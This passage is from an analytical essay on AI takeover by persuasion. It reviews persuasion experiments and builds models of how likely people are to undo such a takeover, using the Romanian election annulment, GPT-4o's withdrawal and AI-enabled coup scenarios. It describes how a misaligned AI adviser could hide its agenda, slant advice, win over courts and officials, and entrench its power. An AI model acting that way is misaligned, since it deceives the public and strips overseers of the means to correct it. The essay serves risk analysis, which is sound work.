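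It is unclear why these changes outlast changes in policy opinions. Perhaps it is because people who give up a false conspiracy theory afterwards find that records, newspapers and experts mostly support the correction, while people who have just warmed to a policy hear arguments on both sides. If this is right, persistence depends partly on what people read and hear afterwards. An adviser that filtered much of what people read could select material that supported its own claims, and the false beliefs it created might then last as long as the true ones do now.

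### Creating a false belief and correcting it

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest experimental model of a takeover followed by a recovery. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against.

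The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened, and a second AI conversation rebutted each false claim. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started. Ordinary GPT-4o produced the same pattern. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, rose to 99% after talking with the chatbot, and fell to 10% after the correction.

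This is very clear evidence that people can let go of what an AI has told them, but the conditions made correction much easier. It came immediately, before anyone had acted on the belief or defended it to friends. The researchers knew that a deception had taken place, had a record of every claim, and could tell people about it with nobody contradicting them. The second AI was honest, and people had no particular reason to distrust it. After a persuasion-led takeover, someone would first have to discover the deception and then convince the public of it, and the AI adviser might be working to prevent both.

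Much of the adviser's influence might also contain nothing false to rebut. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, but it still raised belief by 4.6 points by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. A correction that goes through false claims one by one would have fewer to address here. The AI in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* uses a similar technique when it gives a politician the weakest available counterarguments.

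Before the researchers revealed the deception, people who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory trusted AI slightly more than those who had heard the case against it. This suggests that a misleading AI doesn't necessarily lose people's trust until somebody exposes it.

The fourth experiment, which measured what people were willing to say in public, gives more reason for hope. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory by about 24 percentage points. Promoting the theory raised that share by less than 9 points with each of the three models that usually complied (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4), even though it changed private belief a lot. GPT-5.2, the fourth model, mostly refused to promote the theories.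 If people hesitate to repeat what a deceptive AI has told them but readily pass on corrections, then corrections could spread further than the deception did. However, the posts were only mock posts, and people might feel much safer repeating a trusted adviser's claims than a conspiracy theory.

Relying on AI for the corrections may weaken people's ability to judge claims without it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged whether items were true or false over four weeks, sometimes with a chatbot's help. The chatbot consistently improved their accuracy while they had it. But when they judged new items without it later in each session, their accuracy declined from week to week. People who had used AI to check facts for years might be less able to notice that it had begun to mislead them.

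### Support that only has to last until the decision

A takeover does not require people to stay persuaded. The AI needs enough support for long enough to obtain something it can keep without that support, such as an appointment or a change in the law. Opinion experiments can't show whether it could turn this into lasting control, because that depends on institutions. They do show that AI can get people to act soon after it persuades them.

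In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

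The conversations that changed people's opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 versions tested in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05. In the second, telling the AI to supply information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst of eight ways to get signatures, although it still raised signing by 16 points. Signing rose mostly among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among those who didn't. So an AI seeking power might make considerable progress by mobilising people who already agreed with it, and how quickly converts lose their enthusiasm would matter less.

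In the last experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers who had worked for a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on how much of it they donated. By that measure the persuasion had worn off, but the charity still had the money from the first round.

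A temporary shift in opinion can also decide an election. If the voters in Lin and colleagues' study had gone to the polls the day after their conversations, the result would have stood even though most of the shift disappeared within weeks, and the winner would have held office for four years. Democracies cope with this by holding another election, which is a point in favour of recovery, but only while that election is free and voters can learn about the candidates from somewhere other than the adviser.

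It is unclear how much these effects would matter outside the experiments. A referee in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an earlier version of the voter study, pointed out that the study did not measure turnout or donations at follow-up, and questioned whether a shift of 2 or 3 points would mean much in a real campaign. Signing a petition or giving away part of a small bonus is also far easier than supporting the suspension of a constitution.

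### Fading when the conversations continue

All the follow-ups on political opinion measure how much of the effect remains after the AI has stopped trying to persuade people. That is the right measure for the period after people have switched off the AI adviser. Until then, they would be consulting it every day, and each conversation could restore whatever effect had faded since the last one.

Suppose that a conversation moves someone's opinion by 10 points and that 40% of the shift survives a month. After one conversation the effect is 10 points, and a month later it is 4. If the person has a similar conversation every month and each adds another 10 points, the effect reaches 14 after the second, 15.6 after the third, and eventually about 16.7. In general, if each conversation adds E and a fraction r survives until the next, the effect approaches

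E / (1 − r).

The effect would then fall to about 6.7 points just before each new conversation, instead of towards zero. This probably overstates the AI's influence, because people who already agree have less room to move and may have heard the arguments before. But even if each conversation only brought the effect back up to the original 10 points, it would never drop below 4 with monthly contact, and it would stay higher with weekly contact. So support could last for as long as the AI keeps talking to people, even if the effect of each conversation fades at the measured rate of 60% a month.

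Whether the effects of repeated persuasion add up is an open question, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list among their priorities for future research. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) now provides some of the data, with conversations in which 770 Italian adults discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with the same AI once a week for four weeks. Studies like this lose many participants. In this one, 2,644 people registered, and the 770 who stayed may be unusually fond of talking to chatbots.

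Other studies suggest that regular use strengthens people's attachment to the AI. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that over successive sessions, people in every experimental group rated a chatbot as more competent and useful, felt closer to it, and disclosed more to it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time, although they chose immediately afterwards and the preference might not have lasted. The trusted adviser's power depends more on this sort of trust than on any single opinion. People would have little reason to lose that trust while the adviser remained useful, and they might keep deferring to it on new questions even after forgetting its earlier arguments.

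The adviser might not have to appear to be persuading anyone. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the voter study knew the AI would try to influence them, which leaves its effect in real politics uncertain. But in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with AI systems shifted people's opinions even when the systems had no instructions to persuade. If ordinary use has similar effects, the adviser could provide the renewed contact that sustains a belief by drafting letters and answering questions.

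Other features of the experiments make it hard to say which way they are biased. Their participants were volunteers, usually paid, and people who agree to chat with an AI may be easier to persuade than the rest of the public. Outside an experiment, many people would ignore a political chatbot, and an AI that couldn't hold their attention couldn't renew its influence either. On the other hand, each political conversation dealt with one issue, and afterwards people could read whatever and talk to whomever they liked. An adviser could work on many connected beliefs at once, so that each supported the others. In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, arguing for one conspiracy theory also raised belief in others that the chatbot had never mentioned, which hints at this effect.

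A better test of recovery would have people rely for months on one assistant that slanted its advice on many subjects, then remove the assistant and measure how quickly their views recovered, with and without access to independent sources. Doing this to the public on questions that matter would be hard to justify ethically. Without such a test, existing results mainly support a high R when people have already cut the AI off and can still hear from someone else.

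## What people must do to undo a takeover, and where persuasion interferes

In the persuasion experiments, the researchers decided when the AI stopped talking. After a takeover, the people living under the AI would have to decide that themselves and then make it happen. Enough of them must notice that an AI with aims of its own is in charge. They must also want to reverse this, manage to act together, and have some means of removing the AI that works. The recovery probability is then

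R = N × W × C × M,

where N is the chance that enough people notice, W is the chance that they want a reversal given that they have noticed, C is the chance that they coordinate given both, and M is the chance that they then have adequate means. Each chance covers the whole period before the takeover becomes permanent, including any second or third attempts.

The number of people needed to undo a takeover depends on the country and the moment. A few judges and generals might be enough in one place, while another would need most of the electorate. A small group is easier to alert but also easier for an AI to persuade.

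### A worked example

The figures below are invented, like those in the earlier examples. The weapons-led case is an open seizure of power by force.

| | Persuasion-led takeover | Weapons-led takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Enough people notice (N) | 50% | 100% |
| They want to reverse it (W) | 50% | 100% |
| They coordinate (C) | 70% | 50% |
| They have the means (M) | 90% | 10% |
| Recovery probability (R) | about 16% | 5% |

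Everyone notices an armed takeover and few of its victims would want to keep it, but organising against it can get people killed, and the AI controls the weapons. After a takeover by persuasion, officials still control access to the data centres and citizens can still meet. But there is only an even chance that enough of them realise there is anything to undo, and if they do, only an even chance that they want to undo it.

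In this example, a takeover by persuasion is about three times as likely to be reversed as one by weapons, but it still becomes permanent 84% of the time. Under the assumptions used earlier to compare the two routes, persuasion has a lower expected loss than weapons only if R is above about 80%. At 16%, its expected loss is about 0.034L, more than three times the 0.0095L for weapons. For R to reach 80%, each of the four chances would have to be about 95% if they were equal.

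Persuasion would become the less reversible route if W for persuasion fell from 50% to below about 16%, if M for persuasion fell from 90% to below about 29%, or if M for weapons rose from 10% to above about 32%. Smaller changes are enough in combination. With W at 30% for persuasion and M at 20% for weapons, R is about 9% for persuasion and 10% for weapons. A change that makes persuasion safely recoverable is much harder to find. Even if people were certain to notice the takeover and certain to want it reversed, R for persuasion would be only 63% with the other figures unchanged.

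Multiplying four guesses can also make recovery look less likely than it is. Suppose the adviser is equally likely to be a weak or a strong manipulator. Each step is 90% likely to succeed against a weak one and 10% likely against a strong one. R is about 66% against the weak adviser and almost zero against the strong one, or 33% on average. Someone who judged each step separately would put each at 50% and R at about 6%. That estimate is too low because the later chances are conditional on earlier success. If people have noticed the takeover, the adviser is probably weak, so W is 82%, and C and M are each about 90%.

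Recovery could also happen without these steps. The adviser might break down by accident, or a rival AI might displace it. Both possibilities increase R, although the rival would help only if it then gave power back to people.

### What there would be to notice

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that trusting the AI will mostly be in people's interest, unlike in the usual picture of persuasion, where a salesman tries to talk someone into something. The main question is whether people notice when the AI has persuaded them of something that is off, and care enough about the truth to follow it up. In the discussion, the post's author adds that the damage may come from many decisions that are catastrophic together but not individually.

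Even careful officials would find it difficult to notice a takeover by an AI adviser. An official who caught the adviser in a bad recommendation would see the kind of mistake every human adviser makes. To see an agenda, someone would have to compare hundreds of recommendations across many departments, and the most convenient tool for this would be the adviser itself.

People might not even have a change of mind to look back on. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes warned that developers who train systems on naive customer feedback will tend to get systems that tell people what they want to hear and lock in their existing misconceptions. Nobody has to intend this. People whose existing opinions had only hardened would have little reason to suspect outside influence.

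Developers could improve the odds by restricting what their AIs say about the biggest issues, such as whether AIs are misaligned. The reader who compared AIs with human technical advisers suspects that AI companies will do this. The post's author expects them to try but has no strong view on whether they will succeed well enough, especially if alignment has gone very badly. This worry seems right, because a company with a badly misaligned AI may no longer be able to reliably control what the AI says.

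### Whether persuaded people would want a correction

People who notice an AI's influence may not object to it. Someone can know that a teacher or a church shaped their values and be grateful for it. People might feel the same about an AI, and in a desired dystopia most of them would.

*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes how people might entrench their own values and beliefs. In its most extreme example, which is deliberately silly, some people program a persuasion tool, as a joke, to make its users want to maximise the number of paperclips. They try it on themselves and it works. Under its influence, they decide to keep using and upgrading the tool so that their values never drift back. Kokotajlo doesn't expect anyone to be that foolish, but he does expect some people, and perhaps many, to use such tools to become truer believers in the ideology they already hold. Everyone is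 wrong about something, so they would all be making some of their own errors harder to correct.

Kokotajlo calls the post speculation. He expects persuasion tools to improve gradually while defences improve too, and he gave only a 5% chance that the problem would prove more important than AI alignment. Still, his point about self-use weakens the best evidence for a high R, because people who want to keep a belief can repeat a conversation whose effect would otherwise mostly fade.

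A commenter on Kokotajlo's post raises the most serious objection to treating persuasion as reversible, which is that changes in values are potentially irreversible because "future people would have no interest in reversing them". This objection implies that W in the four-step model could be very small. If W were 5%, R in the example would fall from 16% to under 2%, lower than for weapons, even though people could switch the AI off at any time.

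The commenter is relatively unpersuaded by the reply that later circumstances will favour other values whatever anyone does now, so an AI's influence would fade along with today's values. Eventually many people may deliberately try to make the future good, and values could then stop drifting. Any change that had survived until then would be permanent. The commenter concedes that this could take long enough for present changes to fade first.

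The commenter doubts that persuasion could change people's values enough to make them maximise paperclips, because anyone promoting so strange a goal would lose to persuaders with more attractive ones. That seems right where persuaders compete, but an adviser that controlled most of what people heard would have few competitors. It also wouldn't need people to share its goal, only to value something like harmony or deference to expertise so highly that removing the adviser seemed wrong to them.

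It also matters how bad a future with altered values would be. The commenter assigns a value of 1 to an ideal future, 0 to extinction, and v to a future shaped by the altered values. Preventing the alteration then gains 1 − v, while preventing the extinction of the altered population gains v. Someone who cares equally about both must think v is 0.5. The commenter finds it very hard to justify caring ten times as much about preventing the alteration, which would put v at about 0.09.

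If v is a half, the loss from a permanent takeover by persuasion is only half of L. With R at 16%, the expected loss falls from 0.034L to about 0.017L, which is still nearly twice the figure for weapons. But this discount suits gradual changes in human values better than it suits a takeover. If the AI used its power to pursue its own aims, the values of the contented public might have little influence on the future.

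### Why some people would probably still object

Persuasion rarely convinces everyone. The average effects in the experiments were around 10 points on a 100-point scale, which leaves many people on the side where they started. Churches and political parties have never convinced everyone, despite centuries of practice. People who remained unconvinced by an AI adviser could keep arguing against it and tell others what had changed. They would raise R much less if they lacked votes and allies in the police, since the adviser only needs the support of people who can keep it in place.

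Disagreement can also make coordination harder. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post worries that persuasion tools could make each ideology "stickier" without changing the number of ideologies, and leave fewer sources that all sides trust. In such a society, a large majority might want the adviser gone but be split into factions that each suspect the others of working for it.

The adviser's opponents would probably have AI as well. Kokotajlo thinks it possible but not probable that the correct side of a debate will win more often if every side has powerful software for making arguments. He argues that two decades of widespread internet use, big data and AI do not seem to have had that effect, though suitable rules of debate might achieve it in some fields. The evidence since 2020 is somewhat more encouraging. AI systems that argue from accurate evidence have durably reduced belief in conspiracy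 theories, which suggests that an honest AI would have an advantage on questions with checkable answers. It is less certain that opponents would have an honest AI, because their systems might be copies of the adviser or share its flaws.

Events also show some beliefs to be false. If the adviser declares a bridge safe and the bridge falls down, people have reason to doubt the adviser. Values get much less feedback of this kind, as Kokotajlo points out in the discussion. If people come to care less about governing themselves, no similar event alerts them to the change. The belief that matters most for recovery is that the adviser has no agenda of its own. Events could in principle refute it, but an adviser that behaved well while it needed human support would give people no such evidence until their support no longer mattered.

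The last reason for optimism is that democracies have so far survived human advisers with their own agendas. The reader who made this point in a comment on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* also said it would stop being reassuring if decision-makers could no longer understand the issues, even with advisers arguing against one another, and the simple default choices became catastrophic. Decision-makers would then have to defer to their advisers on a massive scale. So the historical record supports a high R mainly where officials can ignore their advisers without catastrophe.

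### Romania's annulled election

Romania's 2024 presidential election shows people going through most of these steps quickly, on a much smaller problem. Călin Georgescu, a little-known ultranationalist, won the first round on 24 November with nearly 23% of the vote. He had averaged about 5% in the polls, according to OSW's *Romania constitutional court annuls presidential election* (2024). He had not taken part in any televised debates, but Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) describes heavy TikTok promotion that brought him millions of views in the final days.

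The Constitutional Court ordered a recount, found no fraud and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, the president declassified intelligence reports that described manipulation of TikTok, suspicious payments and interference by a foreign state. On 6 December, after second-round voting had begun abroad, the court annulled the whole election. Its reasons included undeclared campaign funding and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI.

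People noticed within days because the result was so far from the polls. In an interview reported in Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections* (2026), Simina Tănăsescu, the court's president, similarly pointed out that Georgescu's popularity had surged while his declared spending was zero. An adviser that earned its influence over several years, with a public record of good forecasts, would not surprise anyone in the same way.

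Agreeing on who was responsible was much harder. Romania Insider says the documents revealed that Russia had prepared the operation. A reader's comment under the Verfassungsblog article quotes the New York Times as reporting that the released documents provided no evidence of a Russian role. The same passage mentions an investigative outlet's finding that a centrist party initially paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu.

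Romanians were also divided over whether to reverse the result. Marcel Ciolacu, the social-democrat candidate, called annulment the only correct solution. Elena Lasconi, the pro-European candidate who was about to face Georgescu in the runoff, accused the court of "trampling on democracy". She had a personal stake, since the ruling cost her a chance at the presidency. But her reaction shows that people can oppose the person who benefits from manipulation and still oppose the remedy.

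Coordination was easy by comparison because a single court made the decision, without needing millions of voters to change their minds or protest. The judges also had adequate means, since the incumbent president could stay in office until a new election. If a court like this remained independent after a persuasion-led takeover, C and M could both be high. But a capable adviser would have strong reason to win over such a court early.

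### The dispute over the remedy

Legal standards are meant to make this kind of correction difficult. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, set out the conditions for annulling elections in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). Voters must normally be able to trust that their vote is final, so annulment should be a last resort. The irregularities must raise genuine and objective doubts about the result, but requiring proof that they changed it would be too strict.

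These rules are hard to apply to persuasion. Officials can often estimate how many votes a counting error affected, but the Venice Commission notes that they cannot easily quantify the effect of a campaign violation. The Commission also finds it hard to see how the form and content of candidates' messages could justify annulment under current European case law. It therefore concentrates on funding and transparency rules, and says that judges must not rely solely on classified intelligence. If an adviser persuaded voters openly, with accurate claims and within the spending rules, a court might have no grounds to act.

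The Venice Commission declined to examine the Romanian court's ruling or the facts of the case, although Tănăsescu said it had backed the court's reasons. According to Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic*, the ruling breached most of the commission's principles. Georgescu also failed in Strasbourg, where the European Court of Human Rights rejected his request for an injunction, as Table.Media's *Council of Europe cautiously criticizes annulment of election in Romania* (2025) reports.

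The rerun took place in May 2025 without Georgescu, whom the Constitutional Court had barred from standing, according to JURIST's *Romania court rejects attempt to overturn election results* (2025). Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, beat the far-right candidate George Simion by 53.6% to 46.4%. Turnout in the runoff was 64.7% (International IDEA, 2025). The recovery succeeded in the sense that the country held another competitive election and a winner took office. But the result can't show whether Georgescu's supporters had changed their minds, because they couldn't vote for him again.

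In 2004, Ukraine's Supreme Court found widespread fraud in the presidential runoff that officials had awarded to Viktor Yanukovych. It annulled the result, and Viktor Yushchenko won the new runoff. A second vote can correct a falsified count by recording what voters wanted in the first place, but if an AI has persuaded them to want something else, even an honest second vote will record their changed preferences.

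The power to annul an election can also serve the wrong side. Simion asked the court to cancel the 2025 result too, alleging fraud and interference by France and Moldova, but the judges were free to reject a weak case and unanimously refused. An AI adviser that had won the judges' trust could use claims of manipulation to disqualify the politicians who had noticed what it was doing. So making elections easier to overturn raises R only if the people who decide are likely to be outside the adviser's influence.

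It also helped that Georgescu had not taken office and that the Romanian presidency has fairly limited powers. The Venice Commission notes that only some legal systems let courts cancel a result after the winner has taken office, and it would restrict this to the most serious violations. Norway's parliament can order a new election by a two-thirds majority, but only if something extraordinary has kept a significant part of the electorate from voting. A takeover by persuasion might not meet that condition, because people guided by a trusted AI adviser might vote in record numbers.

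### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Unlike the Romanian case, OpenAI's attempt to retire a popular model shows what can happen when those in charge can remove an AI but its users want to keep it. The company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they had come to think of the model as a friend or partner. Within about a day, OpenAI promised to bring it back for paying subscribers. It finally retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

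By the standards of the four-step model, one company had almost perfect means, because it ran the AI model on computers it controlled and could withdraw it overnight. It reversed its decision to do so because the withdrawal had consequences it preferred to avoid. For the same reason, the 90% for M in the worked example may be too high if it covers only whether somebody can physically switch the AI off. A government that removed a trusted AI adviser would face angry voters and might also lose the system that drafted its laws and managed its budgets.

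The later retirement is evidence in the other direction, because strong attachment among a small minority delayed the decision by about six months but did not prevent it. By then most users had moved to newer models, which OpenAI could offer as a substitute. A country might find it easier to give up its adviser if it had kept a second one from an independent developer, or enough civil servants who could still do the work.

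OpenAI had corrected GPT-4o once before, in April 2025, when it withdrew an update within days after users complained that the model had started to flatter them. It blamed the flattery on too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Barnes had warned of something close to this in 2021. Users noticed because the flattery was crude and sudden, so they could compare the model with the previous week's version. If the same change had come gradually over two years, they might have mistaken it for politeness.

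There is no sign that GPT-4o sought power or organised the protests, and OpenAI remained in control throughout. The campaign for Georgescu did not involve an AI with its own aims that could respond when officials began to investigate. The Romanian judges and OpenAI's managers could decide without facing an opponent that had spent years advising them on everything else. Neither case therefore provides a value of R for a takeover, and both probably make noticing and coordinating look easier than they would be against an AI working to prevent them.

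## How long the chance of correction lasts and what ends it

The four steps of correction take time, which an AI adviser could use to make its power permanent. The recovery probability, R, therefore depends on whether the country completes those steps before the adviser entrenches itself. A country with alert citizens and independent judges might still fail to recover if the adviser could entrench itself within two years, while a much less alert country might recover if entrenchment took twenty.

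### A race between correction and lock-in

Suppose that people undo the takeover at a constant yearly rate a, and that it becomes permanent at a constant yearly rate b. A constant rate means that the chance of the event in the next month is the same however long people have already waited. The chance that neither has happened after t years is e^(−(a+b)t), so the chance that correction comes first is

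R = ∫₀^∞ a e^(−(a+b)t) dt = a / (a + b).

Without the other, correction would take 1/a years on average and lock-in would take 1/b. If those averages are 5 and 20 years, a is 0.2, b is 0.05 and R is 80%. If lock-in takes only 2 years on average, b rises to 0.5 and R falls to about 29%. The average time until either correction or lock-in happens is 1/(a + b) years, which is 4 years when lock-in is slow and about 17 months when it is fast.

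R depends only on the ratio of the correction rate to the lock-in rate. In the earlier comparison, persuasion ranked below weapons only if R was above about 80%, so the correction rate would have to be at least four times the lock-in rate. If persuasion were ten times as likely as weapons, the threshold would be about 95% with the earlier loss of 0.05L for a takeover that people undo, and correction would need to be roughly 20 times as fast as lock-in. If such a takeover caused no loss, the threshold would be about 90%, and correction would need to be roughly 10 times as fast.

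If AI sped up both processes equally, R would stay the same, but it may not. In an interview that Qureshi introduces, Rose Hadshar of Forethought says it isn't clear that checks and balances that evolved over centuries, at human speed, will work at AI speed. An AI adviser could draft a thousand regulations in the months a court needs to consider one.

The rates probably wouldn't stay constant either. The table fixes the average correction time on the first day at 5 years and varies one thing at a time.

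| What changes | R if lock-in takes 20 years on average | R if lock-in takes 2 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 29% |
| Lock-in comes on a fixed date, after exactly 20 or 2 years | 98% | 33% |
| Correction is impossible for the first 2 years, because nobody has noticed | 72% | 11% |
| The correction rate halves every 2 years | 39% | 20% |

A falling correction rate lowers the chance of recovery most when lock-in is slow. If the rate halved every two years, people would have only a 44% chance of ever undoing the takeover, even if lock-in never happened, because their chance of success each year would shrink too fast for the total to approach 100%.

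The model also assumes that the two rates don't affect each other, that people would succeed eventually if nothing stopped them, and that either outcome is final. In practice, a failed attempt at correction might alert the adviser and make it hurry. If people have only an even chance of ever noticing the takeover, R can't exceed 50%, however slow lock-in is. A country that removed one AI adviser could also fall to another later.

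*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) applies similar reasoning to society as a whole. If society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it should eventually enter one. A takeover that people keep failing to undo is therefore unlikely to stay reversible forever.

### Whether there is a point of no return

The race model measures time from the takeover, but the chance of correction might already have ended by then. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that the date to worry about is the point of no return, when it becomes too late to reduce the risk. This could come years before any AI visibly holds political power.

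Kokotajlo gives three examples. In the first, a superhuman AI is still safely contained, but nobody knows how to align it and rival developers are about to release their own. In the second, weaker AIs are making so much money that political opposition blocks every attempt to slow down. In the third, persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously, although AI isn't yet very capable at anything except persuasion. The courts and data centres would still be there, but R would be close to zero before an AI had won any office.

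A critic in the discussion under *The date of AI Takeover* objects that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions. The critic compares this to catching a falling ball in a net. A net that can hold the ball at up to 49 metres per second works for the first five seconds of the fall, and one that can hold it at twice that speed works for ten. The moment when catching the ball becomes impossible therefore depends on the strength of the net. The critic expects real politics to be too complicated to contain any "usefully identifiable" point. On a pessimistic view, humanity lost some of its chance when OpenAI launched, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

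Kokotajlo agrees that the point of no return is relative, and says he defined it by the influence a particular group has now. Influence lost in the past doesn't count, so the point comes when most of the remaining influence is gone. His post allows that this could happen gradually over several years. Another commenter thinks the useful lesson is that people's influence will shrink well before the disaster, so plans that assume otherwise won't make sense.

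The critic seems right that nobody could put a date on the point of no return, but the race model works without one. The correction rate is roughly the sum of the rates for each method people could use. If elections contribute 0.10 a year, the courts 0.04, mass refusal by soldiers and officials 0.04, and switching off the data centres by force 0.02, the total is 0.2, and with b at 0.05, R is 80%. If the adviser gains control of elections, R drops to 67%. If it then wins over the courts and replaces the soldiers and officials, R drops to 29%. Each method has its own last date, so when the window closes depends on which method is meant.

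"No return" better describes a public that can't remove its AI adviser than one that doesn't want to. People who don't want to remove it this year might want to in ten years, unless by then they have lost the means or something has stopped them from changing their minds. OpenAI, for example, gave up its first attempt to withdraw GPT-4o but succeeded six months later, because it still had the means and users had moved on.

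### When rulers no longer need anyone's cooperation

Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and a ruler can fall if enough of them refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check, even in established democracies.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A leader might openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to that leader alone. Someone might build hidden loyalties into AI systems, which then pass security tests and wait for an order. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack military systems or build weapons in secret. These methods reinforce one another. For example, the head of an AI company could tell a loyal AI workforce to make the next generation secretly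 loyal too, and each generation could do the same to the next until some of these systems were running military equipment.

A coup would not require a fully automated army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Afterwards, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little because AI could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could also replace the allies who helped. If most government revenue came from taxing AI companies, rulers would have less reason to keep citizens prosperous, much as in some countries that depend on oil revenue.

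Two of their scenarios depend heavily on persuasion. In one, a head of state with exclusive access to superhuman AI wins landslide elections through targeted messages, selectively prosecutes opponents, stages a cyberattack and blames it on a foreign power, and finally dissolves the legislature without meaningful opposition. In the other, most of a country's officers rely on the same AI for strategic advice, and a small group hacks it to tell them all at the same time that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. A misaligned AI that the officers already trusted could tell them the same thing without being hacked.

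Most of these plots have human leaders, who might be wrong about whom their AI serves. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect that a coup carried out with deceptively misaligned AI could succeed until the AI systems took power for themselves. An adviser with its own aims could take the same path from the start by recommending robots that would obey it. In the earlier example, people had a 90% chance of adequate means after a takeover by persuasion and a 10% chance after one by weapons. If robots cut the 90% to 10%, R falls from about 16% to under 2%.

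Accountability can weaken long before robots replace soldiers. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems under different kinds of government, finds that centralised data, gaps in oversight and overreliance on automation can all help to erode accountability under any regime. The systems don't have to be accurate or advanced to have this effect.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is more hopeful, at least for opponents of authoritarian rule. It argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. A regime can threaten a disobedient officer or win one over, but an AI agent doesn't fear prison or feel affection for the regime. This is a good reason to doubt that a human dictator could safely replace an army with machines. It is much less reassuring if the machines disobey the dictator because they serve an AI.

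Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that AI systems won't be blindly loyal to leaders by default, since there will be pressure to make them obey the law. They recommend that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers and that no one person be able to command enough of it to stage a coup. Both measures would also help against a misaligned adviser, provided that the suppliers' systems didn't share its aims and that somebody other than the adviser was checking.

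### Using a little time to gain more

Lock-in can happen in stages. A government's leaders might use ten years in power to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. They don't need a method of ruling forever if they can keep extending their rule before it runs out. The philosopher William MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

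Leaders could stay in power for a very long time even if each extension of their rule is risky. Suppose they have a 10% chance of losing power in every period, the first period lasts ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before. They have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, though they would still lose power eventually. But if the chance of losing power started at 20% and halved each period, they would have about a 65% chance of never losing it.

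An AI adviser might first make sure the next government keeps it, then gain influence over who runs the civil service, and only later over the army. None of these steps would look permanent. As MacAskill says, the point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for lasting control. He thinks it may already be possible to reach lock-in escape velocity, and that America's founders might even turn out to have done so. Their constitution has kept some liberal values alive for over 250 years. If the United States led the way to superintelligence and built AI-enforced institutions on those values, they could last far longer.

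Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give further reasons to expect a gradual start. Rulers needn't commit all the resources for stability up front, have all the technology at the beginning or decide at once exactly what to preserve. If AI made wars and power shifts happen much faster, people might also want far more stable institutions just to live out their own lives. Once those institutions existed, making them last much longer might take little extra effort.

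### How AI could enforce a goal indefinitely

*AGI and Lock-in* mainly argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The paper does not predict that anyone will build such institutions.

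An institution of this kind would begin by storing its goal in a form that can handle new situations. The writers of the Bible didn't write down enough for anyone to work out what they would have thought about a new technology. The institution could store a whole mind, either an AI's or perhaps a digital copy of a human's, and consult it about each new case. Computers can protect the stored mind from errors by keeping several copies and using the majority value for each digit. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three independent copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. If the copies were spread around the world, only a global catastrophe or a deliberate campaign could destroy them all.

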